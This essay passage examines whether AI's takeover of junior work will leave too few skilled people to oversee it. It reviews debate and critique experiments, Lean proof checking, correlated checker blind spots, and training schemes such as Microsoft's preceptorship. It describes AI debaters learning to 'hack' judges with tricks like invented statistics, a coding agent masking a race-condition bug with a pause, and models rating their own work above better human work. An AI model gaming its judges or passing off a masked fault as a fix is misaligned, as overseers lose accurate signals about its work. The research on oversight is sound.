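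Whether employers keep training beginners depends largely on how soon a beginner can do something useful that AI can't. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that AI leaves people the hardest work in the firm, such as new kinds of problem and decisions that require knowing the company well. Juniors used to work their way up to it. Now a firm that wants to produce its own experts has to give them this work early, without help, and accept that they will do it worse than a senior would. Training used to provide cheap labour, but now it lowers the quality of the firm's work in ways that clients can see. Firms could measure this drop in quality by comparing juniors' unaided work with seniors' on the same kind of task.

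The models also differ on whether AI speeds up or slows down learning on the job. Experiments with students and programmers have found both effects, but were too short to show how long a beginner takes to become an expert. Firms' promotion records would help if firms promote people for skill and don't simply lower the standard. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors at firms that adopted AI became slightly more likely to be promoted, but job titles don't show whether those juniors had better judgment.

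Staff turnover also matters, because poaching makes general training a bad investment. Young people in jobs exposed to AI have been leaving them less often than before, according to the payroll data, so training them is safer for employers for now. This may not last, because rivals have most reason to poach when experts are scarce, which is also when employers most need to train more.

Finally, high pay for experts would produce enough overseers only if firms wanted oversight as much as society needs it. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm will leave AI's work unchecked when checking costs more than the losses the firm itself expects to bear. Suppose a review costs $50,000 and would catch errors that would otherwise cost the firm $20,000 and its customers $200,000. The review would prevent more in losses than it costs, but the firm saves $30,000 by skipping it. The firm then has no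 reason to hire the reviewer or train the next one, and reviewers' pay won't rise, even if customers badly need their work.

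## Could AI help less skilled judges do the job?

Scalable oversight could make a shortage of experts much less harmful. Neither a professor nor a graduate student knows enough to supervise, unaided, a model that has solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems. A method that lets the professor supervise it might work nearly as well for the student.

The objection can go further. If scalable oversight works, people with modest skill and good tools can judge AI's work, and a shortage of experts does little harm. If it doesn't, AI will eventually get so far ahead that experts can't judge its work either, and training more of them won't help. On this argument, the supply of experts matters only while AI's work is too hard for a non-expert with tools to judge but not yet too hard for an expert. The objection's strength depends on how much the tools help and how long that period lasts.

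### How critique and debate work

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. The policy restricted an existing market, but someone who thinks no supersonic airliner ever flew will probably choose research.

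The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a second AI looks for mistakes in the first one's answer. Suppose the judge is given a fluent but wrong answer that the policy was about research. The critic points out that Concorde began carrying paying passengers in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land three years earlier. The judge can look up both facts in a minute, and together they cast doubt on the answer. She can do this without already knowing any aviation history, as long as she sees why Concorde matters once the critic has mentioned it.

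Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of the same model argue opposite sides, so the wrong answer has a defender too. In Carro and colleagues' version, each copy gets three turns of up to 100 words. Both write at the same time, then read each other's arguments and reply. The model defending "research" might open by saying that Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Its opponent could reply that Britain and France built one anyway. The first model must then either deny that Concorde flew, which is easy to disprove, or argue that one aircraft doesn't amount to a market. The judge then has a narrower question to decide than the original one about policy, and a fair chance of getting it right.

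Supporters of debate expect honest debaters to win because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Developers could then reward honesty by training models on the judges' verdicts. But the judge has to recognise a refutation. If she reliably falls for a certain trick, such as an invented statistic, the training will reward debaters for using it. Researchers call this "judge hacking". Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI debaters learned to hack a weaker AI judge, even though the training also improved accuracy in mathematics.

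### Judges with and without help

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They could use the model however they liked, and the experiment used neither critique nor debate. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and people had five minutes to answer, which was too short to read the whole story.

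| Questions | People alone | Model alone, at its best | People with the model | Experts (published estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Stories | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

The model's help closed about 55% of the gap between non-experts and experts on the exams and 63% on the stories, where people with enough time to read counted as experts. Participants did better than the model partly by checking its claims. They asked for quotations they could find in the story, or restarted the conversation and asked about each possible answer separately to catch contradictions.

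They also became more confident, sometimes too confident. Average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined answer was as confident as the scale allowed, it was wrong about one time in five. The researchers told participants the right answer after each question, so they could see which tactics worked. Real overseers usually lack this advantage.

The published averages leave out two of the ten participants, who did too well without help to count as non-experts. They scored 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues think these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, though they can't fully rule out cheating. Leaving them out made sense for a test of non-experts, but their scores are some evidence against the idea that tools can replace skill, since each did better alone than the others did on average with the model. A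 current model would help much more than one from 2022, though.

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. As Carro and colleagues recount, short debates in 2022 did not help judges answer questions about a story. In 2023 and 2024, debates did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In another 2024 experiment, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The last result matters most for oversight, because an overseer often has all the same documents as the AI and lacks only the ability to make sense of them.

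Newer experiments with human judges are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that reading a debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63% to 70%. Sceptics and people with mainstream views each gained about seven points. Other participants heard from a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and accuracy among those with mainstream views fell from 63% to 56%.

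Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people without expertise in the topics and made sure that about half of them started from a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58% (guessing would give 50%). A single AI advocate made no significant difference (51% before and 49% after). The best result, a rise from 46% to 65%, came from combining the votes of several people who had read the same debate and giving more weight to the more confident. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

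A judge who is right 58% or even 65% of the time on a question with two possible answers is a weak safeguard. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right more often, 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements.

A single assistant helped in Bowman and colleagues' experiment but not in the later ones, probably because the first assistant was meant to give the right answer, while the later AI advocates had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be a good aid to a less skilled judge as long as it is honest, but an overseer's job includes checking whether it is.

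### How much does the judge need to know?

These experiments don't show whether debate helps experts more than it helps novices. Carro and colleagues recruited no experts, and the COVID-19 experiment sorted its judges by belief, which is a poor measure of medical knowledge. To find out, researchers would have to show the same debates to both groups. If novices with help did as well as experts with help, that would strongly support the objection.

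Experiments in which weaker AI models judge stronger ones give some clues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on code and logic problems. Debate worked better than a single advocate in three of them. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judges did much less checking once a critic joined. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, so long debates may be unnecessary.

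Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Two other small models also got worse, though not significantly. Size doesn't explain everything, because Claude Sonnet 4, a far stronger model than Gemma, also seemed to become less accurate.

If people resemble these models, a judge can know less than an expert but must be able and willing to test specific claims. Anyone with a search engine can test the claim about the supersonic aircraft. But if a critic of AI-written code says that two processes can overwrite each other's records under heavy load, the judge has to trace what both processes do, which takes some of the skill that the critique was meant to replace.

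### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, software can take over much of the checking. Mathematicians or AI models can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Barring rare bugs in Lean itself, a proof with a false step won't compile, so nobody has to check the reasoning line by line, however long it is.

Somebody still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

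for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone would notice this mistake, because no proof of a false statement would compile. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the code covered only n = 3, for instance, a correct proof would compile but establish far less than Fermat's Last Theorem.

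A mathematician who knows Lean can spot a mistake in two lines of code, but the meaning of some formal statements depends on thousands of lines. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that the standard library lacks. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the trickiest of these definitions.

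OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who took the code as proof of the main theorem would be wrong about one time in eight.

Experts faced the same difficulty with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written material runs to 1,147 pages. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who published statements about their review. In early November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues,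 2026) explained that the committee was checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use.

On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match, because the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests, which proof checkers do not test for.

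The committee was unusually well qualified to notice this. In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had presented a Lean proof that a much simpler quantum field theory satisfies a set of axioms that carry the name of Arthur Jaffe, another of the five. Lean spared the committee an enormous amount of checking, but the remaining work still needed people who knew the subject deeply. Proof checkers may therefore reduce how many experts oversight needs without reducing how skilled those experts must be.

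Most work outside mathematics has no formal statement to check. No computer can certify that a contract protects the client, or that a literature search has found the most important paper. Software can be partly checked, since automatic tests can show that a program works in the cases somebody thought to test.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An AI that checks another AI's work may miss an error for the same reason the other AI made it. Catalini and colleagues call using AI to verify AI a "tempting shortcut" that creates false confidence, because the systems have correlated blind spots.

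Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors and a checker catches 90% of errors in tests. If it does equally well on the model's errors, 100 get through. But suppose half of the 1,000 errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. It will miss all 500 and a tenth of the other 500, so 550 get through. Tests that use typical human mistakes won't reveal the problem. A person who learned the subject mainly from the same AI might share the misunderstanding too, so it would help if some judges had learned the subject in other ways.

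Catalini and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and there is still little direct evidence. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which an AI wrote a critique of a conference paper. Four people working from the critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The AI gave a rating of 8 and found nothing wrong with its critique. A reviewer who had gone back to the original paper warned that the critique might be biased.

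Discussion among AI judges can help when the judges are different models. Carro and colleagues gave false beliefs to some of the judges on seven-member AI panels, then had each panel discuss a debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on panels that mixed models from several developers, while accuracy went from 51% to 48% on panels of copies of one model. Judges on these uniform panels tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. Mixing models is a sensible precaution, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may still make some of the same mistakes.

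Epoch AI, a research group, found a related problem when its staff graded AI's work by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that standard benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists six models and 11 tasks for Epoch's first round. The tasks came from the group's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

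In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but when people graded their work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

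The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had left the grading to the models, it might have concluded that AI was ready to replace its staff. Epoch is one organisation applying its own standards to a few tasks, so another employer might rank the models differently. But its grades show that skilled people can still see differences in quality that automatic scores miss.

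A human judge is also less independent if she sees the AI's findings before forming her own view. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers checked AI-made video adverts for scenes that showed the product wrongly. With an AI checker's findings on screen, a majority of reviewers marked 58% of scenes as wrong. With the findings hidden, reviewers marked 26% on average. The comparison shows that the checker strongly influenced reviewers, but not whether it helped them catch real faults they would have missed or led them to accept false alarms. Relying on a good checker for years might also weaken reviewers' skill.

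### Testing the method of oversight

Sandwiching relies on experts to assess whether the non-experts succeeded, and most other tests of oversight methods will need experts too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends checking before deployment that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge will verify the critic's claims. A program could mark the answers to that paper's code and logic problems, but no program can reliably mark medical advice or legal drafting.

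This reply to the objection justifies keeping some experts, but perhaps not many. A small group in each field could test a method that thousands of less skilled judges then use. They would have to repeat the tests as models change, since a method that works on one model's mistakes may fail on the next model's. It is also hard to train only the few experts required, because the same training leaves some people much better judges than others. A field probably has to start with many more beginners than the top experts it wants.

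### Will today's beginners be needed as judges?

AI may also improve too fast for beginners' training to matter. In GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work, the human graders averaged 14 years of experience, according to Margondai and colleagues. Someone who starts work in 2026 will have that much experience in 2040. On well-defined tasks where AI has overtaken experts, it has typically taken one or two years to go from well below their level to matching or beating them. On a graduate-level science test introduced in late 2023, experts initially scored 65% and the best model 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year.

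The length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 380, from 12 hours in early 2026 to more than two working years. Anthropic's figures for its own models imply a doubling about every three months.

AI has also improved quickly on other measures. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by people. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*,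 a model whose training began on 28 August 2026 had resolved more than 100 open problems by 21 September, less than a month later, while a doctorate in mathematics takes several years.

People may still be needed as judges after AI passes the experts. An AI wrote the Yang–Mills proof, and people still had to work out what it proved. AI also becomes reliable later than it becomes capable. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis in which the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, AI takes 14 months to make up that difference, and longer to reach the near-perfect reliability that unsupervised work requires. That extends the need for human checking, though perhaps by only a few years.

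Beginners may also become useful judges long before 2040. The 14-year figure comes from the people OpenAI chose, and shorter training may be enough for many tasks, as it may be for colonoscopy. A programmer who starts now and gets good practice could be reviewing difficult code by 2030, but learning to judge whether a formal theorem captures Yang–Mills theory will take much longer.

Today's beginners matter more the longer human judgement remains useful. If AI surpasses it within five years, people who are already experts will do most of the judging, and the greater danger is that they will lose their skills. If AI stays near expert level for 15 or 20 years, many of those experts will have retired, and oversight will depend on people who are now starting out or still at school. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his job with AI and found that it failed at every task, but he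 forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

Employers have to decide whether to keep training people before they know which forecast is right. If they train people who turn out not to be needed, they lose the cost of the training. If they stop training and AI progress slows, they will need experienced people, who take ten years to produce.

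## How can people learn and stay in practice when AI does the routine work?

Employers that keep training people have to replace the practice that junior work used to provide. They could use simulated cases or AI tutors, pay senior staff to teach, keep some real tasks for people, or choose AI tools that make people think for themselves. Researchers have tested simulation and AI tutoring by checking what people can do afterwards without help. Most of the other ideas are only proposals, although Microsoft began trying one of them in 2026.

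### Simulated cases

A junior doctor can practise putting a tube into a large vein on a mannequin, get corrected, and repeat it until she meets a set standard. Udani and colleagues, in *Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice Improves Clinical Performance in Spinal Anesthesia*, explain that simulators suit Ericsson's deliberate practice because trainees can repeat a procedure safely and get feedback at once. A hospital ward rarely allows this, because patients don't arrive in order of difficulty and a doctor can't ask a patient to let her try again.

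In 2011, McGaghie and colleagues combined 14 studies that compared this sort of training with ordinary clinical teaching. Doctors and students who trained on simulators did much better, with a combined effect of 0.71, which is large for education research. Most of the studies taught a single procedure, such as inserting a tube or doing keyhole surgery. *Simulations as a mode of clinical training in healthcare professions*, a later review, describes the advantage as better acquisition of specific clinical skills. These results don't show that simulation would teach someone to decide which procedure a patient needs.

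Some of these comparisons also favour simulation unfairly. Walsh (2014), in *Comment on "Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice Improves Clinical Performance"*, points out that half of the trainees in Udani and colleagues' study got the normal course plus practice on a simulator, while the others got only the normal course. People who get more teaching would be expected to learn more. A firm that has lost its junior work to AI needs to know whether simulation can replace real practice, which this comparison does not test.

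Nursing schools have tested whether simulation can replace some practice with patients. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* found three studies that compared whole courses with more or less simulation. Two reported similar results either way, and the third favoured more simulation. In the largest, which Hayden and colleagues published in 2014, ten American nursing schools used simulation in place of up to half of some students' hours with patients. Those students passed the licensing exam about as often as the others, and their managers rated them about as highly six months into their first jobs. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, σ must have been close to 1 for these students, though they still spent at least half of their practice hours with real patients.

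Other professions may find it hard to copy this success. Of the 42 studies in the nursing review, 31 gave no details of how the staff who ran the simulations were prepared, and only two explained it properly. *Evaluation of teaching effect of first-aid comprehensive simulation-based education* cites research in which simulation worked best when the cases got gradually harder, learners repeated them and feedback came quickly. A software company that buys a set of exercises and gives them to new recruits without guidance shouldn't expect the same results.

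Simulated cases also have to be varied enough. A typical developer at Google reviews about 200 changes a year, and nobody chose them to make a particular point. Someone would have to prepare a comparable number of exercises. This takes relatively little work in software because companies keep every past version of their code. A trainer can take a bug fixed last year, find the change that introduced it, and ask the learner whether to approve that change. Law firms could similarly use old contracts that ended in disputes, and a beginner in research could repeat a literature search that experts have already completed.

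Such archives are limited because they contain only errors that somebody eventually found. Most of those errors were made by people, so trainers would have to keep adding recent AI mistakes and would need experts to recognise them.

Simulation training can pay for itself where mistakes are expensive. Cohen and colleagues estimated in 2010 that training doctors on simulators to insert tubes into veins cost a Chicago hospital about $112,000 a year and saved it more than $700,000 by preventing infections. The prevented infections are also some evidence that the skill carried over to patients. The hospital that paid for the training collected the savings within a year, but if better judgement takes five years to develop, the savings may go to whoever employs the trainee by then.

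### AI as a teacher

The most expensive part of an apprenticeship is the time of the senior colleague who watches each attempt and explains what went wrong. Fazlollahi and colleagues at McGill University tested in 2022 whether AI could do this job for 70 medical students who were learning to remove a simulated brain tumour. One group got feedback from an AI tutor that compared their movements with those of skilled surgeons, another got feedback from a human expert over a video link, and a third got none. The students with the AI tutor improved most, according to software that scored their technique.

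A later analysis by the same group found that the AI tutor's students handled the instruments more safely but moved more slowly and worked less efficiently. Nobody had intended this loss of speed and efficiency, and a surgeon standing beside the students might have noticed it. In a 2025 trial by Giglio and colleagues, students did better when a human instructor used the AI's measurements to decide what to teach than when the AI taught them alone. These trials tested students within a session or so, on a task where software could measure every hand movement.

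The longest record of people learning from machines that far surpass them comes from board games. In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Shin and colleagues later used a modern Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. Move quality had changed little for decades, then rose after AI overtook people. Professionals also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than earlier novelties. Choi and colleagues found that players improved most early in the game, and that younger players gained more than older ones. Openings are the easiest part to memorise, so some of the gain may be recall rather than better judgement.

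Chess computers arrived at different times in different countries, which allowed Gaessler and Piezunka to compare players who could train with them and players who couldn't. The machines helped players who had few strong human opponents, which is encouraging for beginners at firms with few senior staff. But they were an imperfect substitute for human opponents, because they didn't make human mistakes and so gave players no practice at exploiting those mistakes.

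Chess and Go probably make AI look like a better teacher than it would be in many other fields. Both games meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions almost perfectly, since every game has a definite result and a strong program can rate each move at once. A language model that corrects a contract may be wrong, and the beginner who needs the correction is least able to tell. Software is in between, because automatic tests can confirm some corrections but not advice about how to organise a program.

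Tournament rules matter at least as much, because they forbid players from consulting a program during a game. A professional who relies on a program for all the thinking in training will soon start losing. A programmer, by contrast, can use her coding agent at work every day, and her employer pays for the result however she gets it.

### A senior engineer for every few beginners

The most detailed plan for new programmers comes from *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, and Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice-president. They borrow the idea of a preceptor from nursing, where an experienced nurse guides a new one through her first months on a ward. In their version, a senior engineer takes on three to five beginners for at least a year, in a team that builds a real product.

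One of their examples shows what the beginners would learn. An AI agent was trying to fix a program that crashed because two operations sometimes happened in the wrong order. It added a short pause, which might stop the crash from appearing in tests but would leave the fault in place. A beginner could easily take this for a repair. When an engineer challenged the agent, it admitted that its reasoning was wrong. But Russinovich and Hanselman warn that agents also abandon correct reasoning when a user objects, so a beginner can't test an agent's work by arguing with it and needs someone who knows why the pause doesn't help.

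Beginners would sit in on everything, including instructing the agents, finding errors and reviewing code, and would ask why an output fails. Their preceptors would explain judgements that experienced engineers usually make without comment. Preceptors would also read beginners' conversations with the coding assistant to find out what the beginners had misunderstood.

Sarma (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that they were writing down their tacit knowledge as standards and background information for AI agents. Beginners could presumably read the same documents. About 37% of the answers concerned work that had been beyond the developers' reach, where they are least able to check what AI produces. Sarma warns that developers whose judgement doesn't keep up will become "hollow orchestrators", approving work they can no longer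 assess.

Russinovich and Hanselman accept that beginners reduce a team's output at first, but want companies to hire them anyway, so that they can eventually replace senior staff rather than to get more code written. Their plan would still train fewer beginners than the old arrangement. They say companies commonly had about ten early-career developers for each technical lead, so a company with 100 leads might have employed 1,000. If all 100 leads became preceptors with three to five learners each, there would be places for 300 to 500, and they expect only some senior engineers to take on the role.

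Microsoft now has a programme of this kind called PRAISE, the Preceptorship for AI-accelerated Software Engineering, which Russinovich and Hanselman announced in October 2026 in *What will new developers do when AI writes the code?* (2026). Carnegie Mellon University provides the academic part. *Microsoft and CMU Team Up To Train Early Career Software Engineers* (Williams, 2026) describes a participant who works full-time for Microsoft in Seattle and takes the university's courses online. This autumn's courses cover the use of machine learning in real products and software engineering with AI. At work, each participant has a senior engineer as preceptor.

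PRAISE is too new for anyone to know whether its graduates will be better judges of code. Its founders say they don't want newcomers to go on "coding as though AI never arrived", so it may improve people's work with AI without doing much for their unaided skill. Microsoft could find out by comparing participants with similar recruits who have no preceptor, testing both groups with and without AI. Microsoft chooses who takes part, so comparing participants with everyone else would be misleading unless it chose them at random from suitable applicants.

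Poaching is the obvious threat to such a scheme, and its founders know it. In *A Public 1-1 for Software Engineering Preceptorship*, an episode of Russinovich and Hanselman's podcast, one of them says that "the whole thing just won't work" if Microsoft does the training and everyone else does the hiring, and that universities would have to lead. That would spread the cost, but a university can't easily supply a real product or the senior engineers who know it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports a more hopeful argument, that good mentoring gives people a reason to stay, but nobody has tested that on PRAISE either.

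### Tasks held back from AI

A company could also let beginners do some real work that AI would do faster. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests building this into software that divides a project into parts and assigns each part to an AI agent or a person. If the software considered only speed and cost, people would get the rare hard cases without the routine work that prepares them. The paper suggests that the software should "perhaps occasionally" accept a small loss of efficiency and give a person a task that AI could have done.

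For beginners, Tomašev and colleagues propose a more systematic approach called "curriculum-aware task routing". The system would track what each junior can do and choose tasks she could manage with help but not yet alone. AI would help a lot at first and less as she improved. A junior programmer might begin by filling in a function that an agent has outlined and written tests for. A few months later she would get only the tests, and eventually only a description of what the function should do. They prefer this to having juniors watch AI agents work, which they consider too passive.

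They haven't built or tested such a system, but educational psychologists have tested withdrawing help gradually. In 2002, Renkl and colleagues gave students worked examples with more and more of the steps missing. They later solved similar problems better than students who had alternated between complete examples and unaided problems. The lessons were short and covered school and university subjects, so it is uncertain how well the method would work over several years in a job.

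The system would also need to detect when a junior is ready for less help. Balepur and colleagues' trial of coding agents showed that finished work is a poor guide to this. A system that tracked only results might withdraw help too soon, or miss that a junior was depending on it. The system would therefore have to give juniors some tasks to do without AI.

A Japanese hospital put AI in only half of its endoscopy rooms, and its doctors kept their unaided skill. This is the closest thing to a test of whether trained experts stay in practice when some work is reserved for them to do without AI. The Polish doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they apparently got worse. Alternating may therefore help but not be enough.

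Choosing which tasks to reserve for beginners involves a trade-off between safety and useful practice. Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks partly by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. Deleting a database, for example, is harder to reverse than drafting an email. Harmless, reversible tasks are sensible for a beginner's first months. But an overseer is most useful when a mistake is dangerous, so beginners also need to work on serious cases, with a senior colleague checking before anything takes effect.

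The cost of reserving work for people is fairly easy to estimate. If a trainee earns $70,000 a year and spends one day a week on tasks that AI could have done, her employer pays her $14,000 a year for that day, plus the cost of having someone correct her work. The employer gets some usable work in return. Clients may object if the work takes longer, especially if they pay by the hour.

### Tools that make people think first

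Some proposals would change the AI tool rather than the tasks. Mitchell and colleagues list several such changes for AI agents. The simplest is to have a person record her own view before she sees the agent's. Others would let her choose whether to see the agent's answer at all, or require her to answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before she approves a risky step. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to have people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and to rotate staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work.

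Recording a view first mainly guards against automation bias, while regular unaided work guards against deskilling. Neither helps much if a beginner doesn't yet know enough to form a useful view, unless someone also explains her mistakes.

Experiments have tested a few of the measures. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues asked about 200 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These groups followed bad advice less often than people who saw the AI's recommendation and explanation straight away. They also liked these designs less, and people who enjoy hard thinking gained the most.

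People may follow bad advice less often without learning anything, though. Gajos and Mamykina tested for both in 2022, using similar decisions about food. People who saw an AI's recommendation and explanation made better choices, but were no better afterwards without the AI. The same was true of people who made their own choice before seeing both. People learned only when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation, so that they had to work out the answer themselves.

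This raises doubts about tools that ask for the user's answer first. Answering first helps people learn only if they then think about why their answer was wrong, and they can switch to the machine's answer without doing so. The experiments were brief, online and about nutrition, so reviewers with more at stake might pay closer attention. But a designer who wants a code review tool to teach should consider having it point to the relevant lines and explain the rule that applies, without giving a verdict until the reviewer has reached one.

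Some coding assistants and chatbots have modes meant for learning. Claude Code has had one since 2025 that leaves small parts of a program for the user to write. ChatGPT's study mode, from the same year, asks guiding questions. Russinovich and Hanselman want a similar mode for new engineers. It would question them about a problem before writing any code, test them on the main ideas and keep a record of their weaknesses.

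The evidence for learning modes is mostly indirect. The guarded tutor in the Turkish schools prevented a loss of learning but produced no gain, and the programmers in the Trio trial who did well by asking only about concepts had chosen that approach rather than being assigned it. A learning mode may therefore let people use AI without learning less, which would still be valuable at work, where people often have to use AI.

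### When a faster way is available

All of this depends on people choosing the slower method when a faster one is available, and many won't. Even in the pilots of the Trio trial, where participants had no deadline from a manager, the researchers struggled to stop the group assigned to work without AI from using it.

Poulidis and colleagues found something similar in 2025 among chess students, who presumably wanted to improve. Over three months, some students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while the training program decided when to offer help to the others. Those who could ask freely improved only about half as much. A learning mode that users can switch off may therefore fail the people who need it most, and an employer who is serious about it would have to require it for certain tasks.

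Employers would also have to stop rewarding output at the expense of checking and learning. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets for people who oversee AI, because such targets penalise careful checking. They also penalise beginners for taking time to learn. If a firm ranks its engineers by how many changes they complete, a junior who writes a function by hand to learn how it works risks her job.

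Governments could share the cost of training. Since 2017, Britain has charged large employers 0.5% of their pay bill and let them spend the money on training apprentices. A company that trains nobody still pays, so it can't avoid the whole cost of training by hiring people trained elsewhere. But the money covers courses and assessment, not wages. For a firm whose juniors now produce less than they are paid, their wages and the time senior staff spend teaching them are the larger expense.

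Supervision is another way to get people to do the slow work. Russinovich and Hanselman propose that preceptors read beginners' conversations with the coding assistant. Preceptors would then see who asks for the answer every time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. A beginner who suspects this may stop asking the assistant basic questions, or ask them on her own phone, so the preceptor won't find out what she doesn't understand.

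## How much unaided skill should be kept, and how can it be tested?

Staff get less work done while they practise without AI, so employers need to know how much practice is enough. Gan and Gan consider a company that maintains an important software service. Its staff review code changes with the help of an automated checker, which finds most of the errors. Under the company's safety plan, experienced staff will review changes without the checker if it breaks down. Gan and Gan ask what would show that the staff could still do this.

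The company needs verification capacity, which is its people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker. The plan has to name the kind of error because someone who is good at finding one kind may be poor at finding another. The checker fails if it crashes, but also if the software changes so much that the checker can no longer handle some of the work.

### Hits and false alarms

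A test of reviewers has to measure both the hit rate, which is the share of faulty changes a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound changes she flags by mistake. The hit rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer who rejected every change would catch every error. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 of 100 faulty changes, but one wrongly flags 5 of 100 sound changes and the other flags 40. The second is much worse at telling good code from bad, and has the same hit rate only because she flags changes more readily.

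Psychologists combine the two rates in a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. The first reviewer's d′ is therefore about 2.5 and the second's about 1.1. A reviewer who is only guessing will flag sound and faulty changes equally often, so their d′ is 0.

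Evidence from independent sources adds up in d′ squared, for the same reason that the average of four measurements is twice as precise as a single one. In Gan and Gan's model:

d′² = what anyone could notice + what expertise adds + what the checker adds

In the middle example, staff wrongly flag 5% of sound changes. They detect 91.1% of errors with the checker (d′ = 2.99, d′² = 8.96) and 50.0% without it (d′ = 1.645, d′² = 2.71), so the checker adds 6.25 to d′². People with no training in the task could supply 0.25 of the remaining 2.71, and the staff's expertise supplies the other 2.46. To detect 90% of errors without the checker, that expertise would have to supply 8.31, more than three times as much as it does now.

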